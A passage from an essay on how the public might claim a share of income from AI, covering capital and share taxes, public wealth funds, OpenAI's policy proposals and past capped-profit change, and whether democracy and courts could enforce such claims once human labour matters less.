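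An owner who reinvests almost everything would also pay almost no tax. For that later stage they propose taxing AI capital directly, at around 4 percent a year in the simple version described earlier. The best rate is sensitive to the assumptions, and rises to about 11 percent if machines return 20 percent a year and people are less willing to wait for their share of that growth.

They also suggest that governments acquire shares now, through a public investment fund or by giving shares to every citizen, as insurance against not knowing what AI will do. The case for hurrying is reasonable, but a fund that buys shares at the market price makes an unusual profit only if AI earns more than investors already expect. It protects people against a surprise without giving them anything that the sellers thought valuable. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an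 AI company that had no input into the analysis.)

A tax paid in shares would transfer more. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to give the public part-ownership of companies that make generative AI. If every AI company had to issue new shares to a public fund each year, equal to 2 percent of its total after the issue, and the fund never sold any, the public would own a third of each company after twenty years. In the worked example, a third is enough to make the majority stop taxing for its own benefit. But investors would expect the levy, and losing 2 percent a year would discourage them much as a tax on capital would. Taking the shares all at once would avoid this only if investors didn't expect the government to do it again.

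Sweden tried a version of this. In 1976 Rudolf Meidner, an economist for the national union federation, proposed that large companies give union-controlled funds new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year. Business owners fought the plan, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in 1983. The government introduced a much weaker version in 1984, but the funds depended on an electoral majority, and a new government abolished them after winning the 1991 election.

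*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi 2026) estimates how productive AI must become, at the tasks machines can do, before the public's share of AI income could pay for a transfer worth 11 percent of American national income, about the size of a universal basic income. If the public collected roughly 15 percent of that income, AI would have to be five to seven times as productive as automation without AI. At 33 percent, about 3.2 times would be enough. Taking all of it would lower the figure to about 1.5 by the same formula, so most of the reduction comes from raising the share from 15 to 33 percent. Nationalizing the companies could also raise their costs, which would reduce the benefit.

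Nayebi points to Singapore and Abu Dhabi as places where governments collect investment returns as well as taxes. Both show that public ownership can raise money, but neither is a good example of citizens controlling it. State ownership gives people a claim on machine income only to the extent that they have a claim on the state.

In April 2026, OpenAI released *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a list of policy ideas (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*). It calls for a "Public Wealth Fund" to provide for every citizen, including those who own no investments (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). According to The Decoder, the fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the rest of the economy, and OpenAI admits that the gains might otherwise concentrate in a few firms like itself.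 OpenAI also proposes moving taxes from payrolls towards company profits and capital gains.

The proposal costs OpenAI little until a government adopts it, and the company's history is a reason for caution. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised everything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled it. In 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the shares instead. Those shares are worth more than the old promise if OpenAI does moderately well, and much less if it earns a large part of the world's income. The people the old promise was meant to benefit had no vote on the change, although the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed it.

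Governments have done less. An American law of 2025 puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028, invested mainly in American shares. At a return of 5 percent above inflation, this would grow to about $2,400 by the time the child turned 18. The child owns the account and can't lose it through a vote on next year's budget, but the money would cover only a month or two of living expenses.

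Drago and Laine go further and recommend a public fund that holds stakes in highly automated companies and must pay a fixed percentage to citizens, along with constitutional guarantees of basic needs. They also want to keep F high by building AI tools that make people more productive and by giving each person an AI agent that earns income on his behalf. The state would then tax the person, not the agent. But anyone could rent a similar agent, and competition would push its earnings down towards the cost of running it. Drago and Laine answer that each agent would draw on its owner's judgment and local knowledge, which rivals could not easily copy. That could work for a while, but it assumes that people still have something to contribute. Shares in the data centres would give people an income even if they did not.

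Their advice on who may own things is easier to defend. They would act now to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, before any company wants to allow it. The ban would keep people as the legal owners of machine income, though it would not determine which people.

### Who would enforce the claim

Alaskans had votes, courts and jobs when the state cut their dividend. If they had no work to withhold and could not use force, any claim they had on machine income would depend on whether someone else was willing to uphold it.

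Olson thought that property is safe only under a government strong enough to protect it and unable to take it. In his account, limited government usually begins by accident, when the groups that have brought down a ruler are too evenly matched for any of them to replace him and too mixed together to split the country into smaller autocracies. Each leader then does better by sharing power than by fighting on. In England the civil wars had produced no lasting winner, so after 1689 the leading groups settled on a Parliament that included them all, independent judges and a Bill of Rights.

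Several companies and states with comparable AI systems might reach a similar bargain. But the settlement of 1689 was between people who already had power, and it left most of the English without a vote. Olson suggested that other groups won the vote later because people who had it profited from dealing with them and would have struggled to suppress them. People with no useful work and no means of resisting would have neither advantage, though they already have votes, which the English labourers of 1689 lacked. A company or party losing to a rival might look for allies among them, but only while elections still decided something the rival needed.

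States have existed for about five thousand years, but very few were democratic until the last two centuries. In his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, suggests that democracy may have spread because of conditions that came with industry, and that automation could end those conditions. Workers could no longer threaten to strike, and rulers would no longer need human soldiers and police.

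Most of those undemocratic states were poor farming societies, so their number is weak evidence about what would happen to a rich democracy. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell once its income per head was higher than Argentina's in 1975. Machines could make today's democracies many times richer than that. Nobody knows whether these democracies survived because they were rich or because most of their people produced the wealth, since the two have nearly always gone together. Oil has made a few countries rich without most of their people producing the wealth, and the results vary. The Gulf monarchies grew rich without becoming democratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

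Writing the claim into a constitution helps if judges have the power to enforce it. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to adequate housing. In 2000 the country's Constitutional Court ruled in favour of Irene Grootboom, who was living with hundreds of others on a sports field, and found that the government had to make reasonable provision for people in desperate need. The elected government accepted the ruling, but the court had not ordered it to give her a house, and she died in 2008, still living in a shack.

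People who no longer work might still have savings to withhold, at least until the breakaway that Edhan and Hellman describe. Before then, savers could in principle demand permanent shares in return for their money. But Edhan and Hellman find that an investor who looks ahead starts relying less on workers' savings while they are still useful to him, because he expects wages to fall. Savers may therefore have less time to strike that bargain than they expect, and they would have to overcome the same collective action problem as any other large group.

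Claims on companies in another country depend on that country's courts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They had strong reasons, but the freeze showed that a state's foreign investments are safe only as long as the host governments allow it. A poor country that put its savings into American AI companies would have a better claim on machine income than one that owned nothing, but it could not enforce that claim against the United States.

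Control over the machines would be safer than income from them, but shares do not always carry control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and has about 61 percent of the votes, so a public fund could own a third of the company and lose every vote against him. A fund with enough votes could insist on outside inspectors, or require several independent bodies to agree before anyone changed whom the AI systems obeyed. But if the government directed the fund, it would control both the machines and their income, and it would need its citizens less than any government that lived on their taxes. The fund would need directors whom neither the government nor the companies could dismiss, and keeping them in place would require the balance of power that Olson described.
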